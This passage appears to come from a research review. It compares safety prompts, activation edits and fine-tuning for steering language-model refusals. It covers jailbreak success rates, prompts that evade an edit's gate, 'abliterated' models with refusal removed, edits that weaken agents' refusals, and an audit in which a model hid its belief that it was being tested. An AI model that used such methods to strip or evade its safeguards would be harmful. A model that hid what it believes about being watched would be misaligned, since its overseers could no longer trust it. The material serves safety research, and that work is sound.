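The table gives some of the 2B model's results, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 2. The "learned edit" is A-PSR, which trains a direction and a gate that varies the edit's strength from token to token. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

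| Method | Concept gained, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Learned edit | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The learned edit expressed the concepts most strongly, but its replies were less relevant to the user's question. Difference in means, the starting point for most refusal edits, gained a third as much as prompting and did more damage. It was nearly as effective in other languages as in English, but it lost more than twice as much relevance and fluency in those languages, so testing it only in English would underestimate the damage.

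In both models, no activation edit got more of the concept into the replies than prompting did unless it also caused more harm across eleven side effects combined.

Editing may work better for refusal than for an arbitrary concept, because chat models already have a mechanism for refusing and an edit only has to trigger it. Yang and colleagues also made all their single-layer edits at layer 20, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that layer 15 worked best for refusal vectors in the same 2B model. And unlike many people who write jailbreaks, the users in this test weren't trying to defeat the prompt. Such attempts may be why O'Brien and colleagues' safety prompt added only 11 points to refusals on WildGuard.

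Editing offers finer control than prompting because the edit's strength, λ, can take any value. Some weak edits improved scores on unrelated tests, but the gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the vector. The improvement therefore depended on what the vector encoded and wasn't just an effect of disturbing the activations slightly.

### Training that reshapes hidden states

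Fine-tuning usually teaches a model which words to write. It can also teach the model which hidden states to have. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, distinguishes this from steering vectors: the developer defines a loss on the hidden states and trains the model to reduce it. HARC, which trains harm and refusal signals to rise together, belongs to this family. So do circuit breakers, which train a model so that its hidden states on harmful text end up at right angles to the original ones:

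harmful text: max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

ordinary text: ‖h_new − h_old‖

The second loss keeps hidden states on ordinary text close to their original values. Representation bending is similar, and uses the vector arithmetic of steering in its training loss.

Training of this kind has an advantage over an added vector because the later layers can adapt to the altered hidden states. When a vector is added without training, those layers receive hidden states they were never trained on. A training penalty on changes to how the model processes ordinary text also helps preserve normal behavior. HARC cut jailbreaks sharply without lowering general ability, which is consistent with this.

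Ordinary fine-tuning can have worse side effects than an edit. In the RoleRef experiments, both full fine-tuning and LoRA lowered scores on ordinary questions more than editing did. The choice also depends on practical matters:

| | Safety prompt | Activation editing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Write and test some text | Collect examples, then choose a layer, a strength and perhaps a gate | Collect examples and run training |
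| Cost per request | Extra tokens to process | A few vector operations | None |
| Undoing it | Delete the text | Set λ to 0 | Restore the old weights, or detach the LoRA matrices |
| Access required | Ability to send text | Hidden states while the model runs | Weights, or a fine-tuning service |

A customer who uses a model only through a company's interface can write a safety prompt but can't edit the model's hidden states unless the company offers that. Neither prompting, editing nor training protects an open-weight model from its own user, because that user can delete the prompt, leave out the edit or train the refusals away.

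An attacker who can only send text can't switch off an edit directly, but can still write prompts that produce hidden states a gate doesn't detect. Fine-tuning has much the same weakness, as HARC's results on requests disguised as code show.

### Larger models, agents and deployed systems

O'Brien and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters. The best evidence on model size comes from Li and colleagues' tests on Qwen models. The same increase in the added vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction had about 1.5 times as large an effect in the 32B model as in the 7B one, and they conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But cosine similarity ignores length, and the edit adds the vector at its full length. If the vectors were longer in the larger models, the effect would grow even if sensitivity stayed the same. The side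 effects also did not keep growing with model size. Under the template that sets the opening sentence, the average change in jailbreak success was 20.6 points in the 14B model and 12.7 in the 32B model.

In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) edited models as large as the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and found that the models largely kept their general knowledge and ability to call software functions. However, these edits weakened refusals instead of strengthening them. An agent that refuses too readily could abandon a harmless task halfway through, so a test of edits that strengthen refusals would have to count unfinished tasks as well as refusals.

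Reasoning models need separate tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that different chains of thought from the same prompt often lead to different decisions about refusing. The reasoning could therefore weaken or reverse the effect of an edit made at the end of the prompt before the reply begins. An edit at every token would last, but it would also act on hundreds or thousands of reasoning tokens, where small errors can build up. Comparing the two edits on hard maths problems, and scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer, would show whether the loss of effect or the build-up of errors matters more.

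People already widely share models edited to remove refusals. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction. Individuals upload most of them, and people have downloaded some of them millions of times.

Developers can also read a model's activations without editing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Its use in the audit is not an example of a developer deploying an edit.

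A detector for harmful requests works in the same way. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* used the activity of safety neurons to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether its reply would be harmful. If such a detector raises a false alarm, a second model can check the request, and the original model's hidden states are unchanged.
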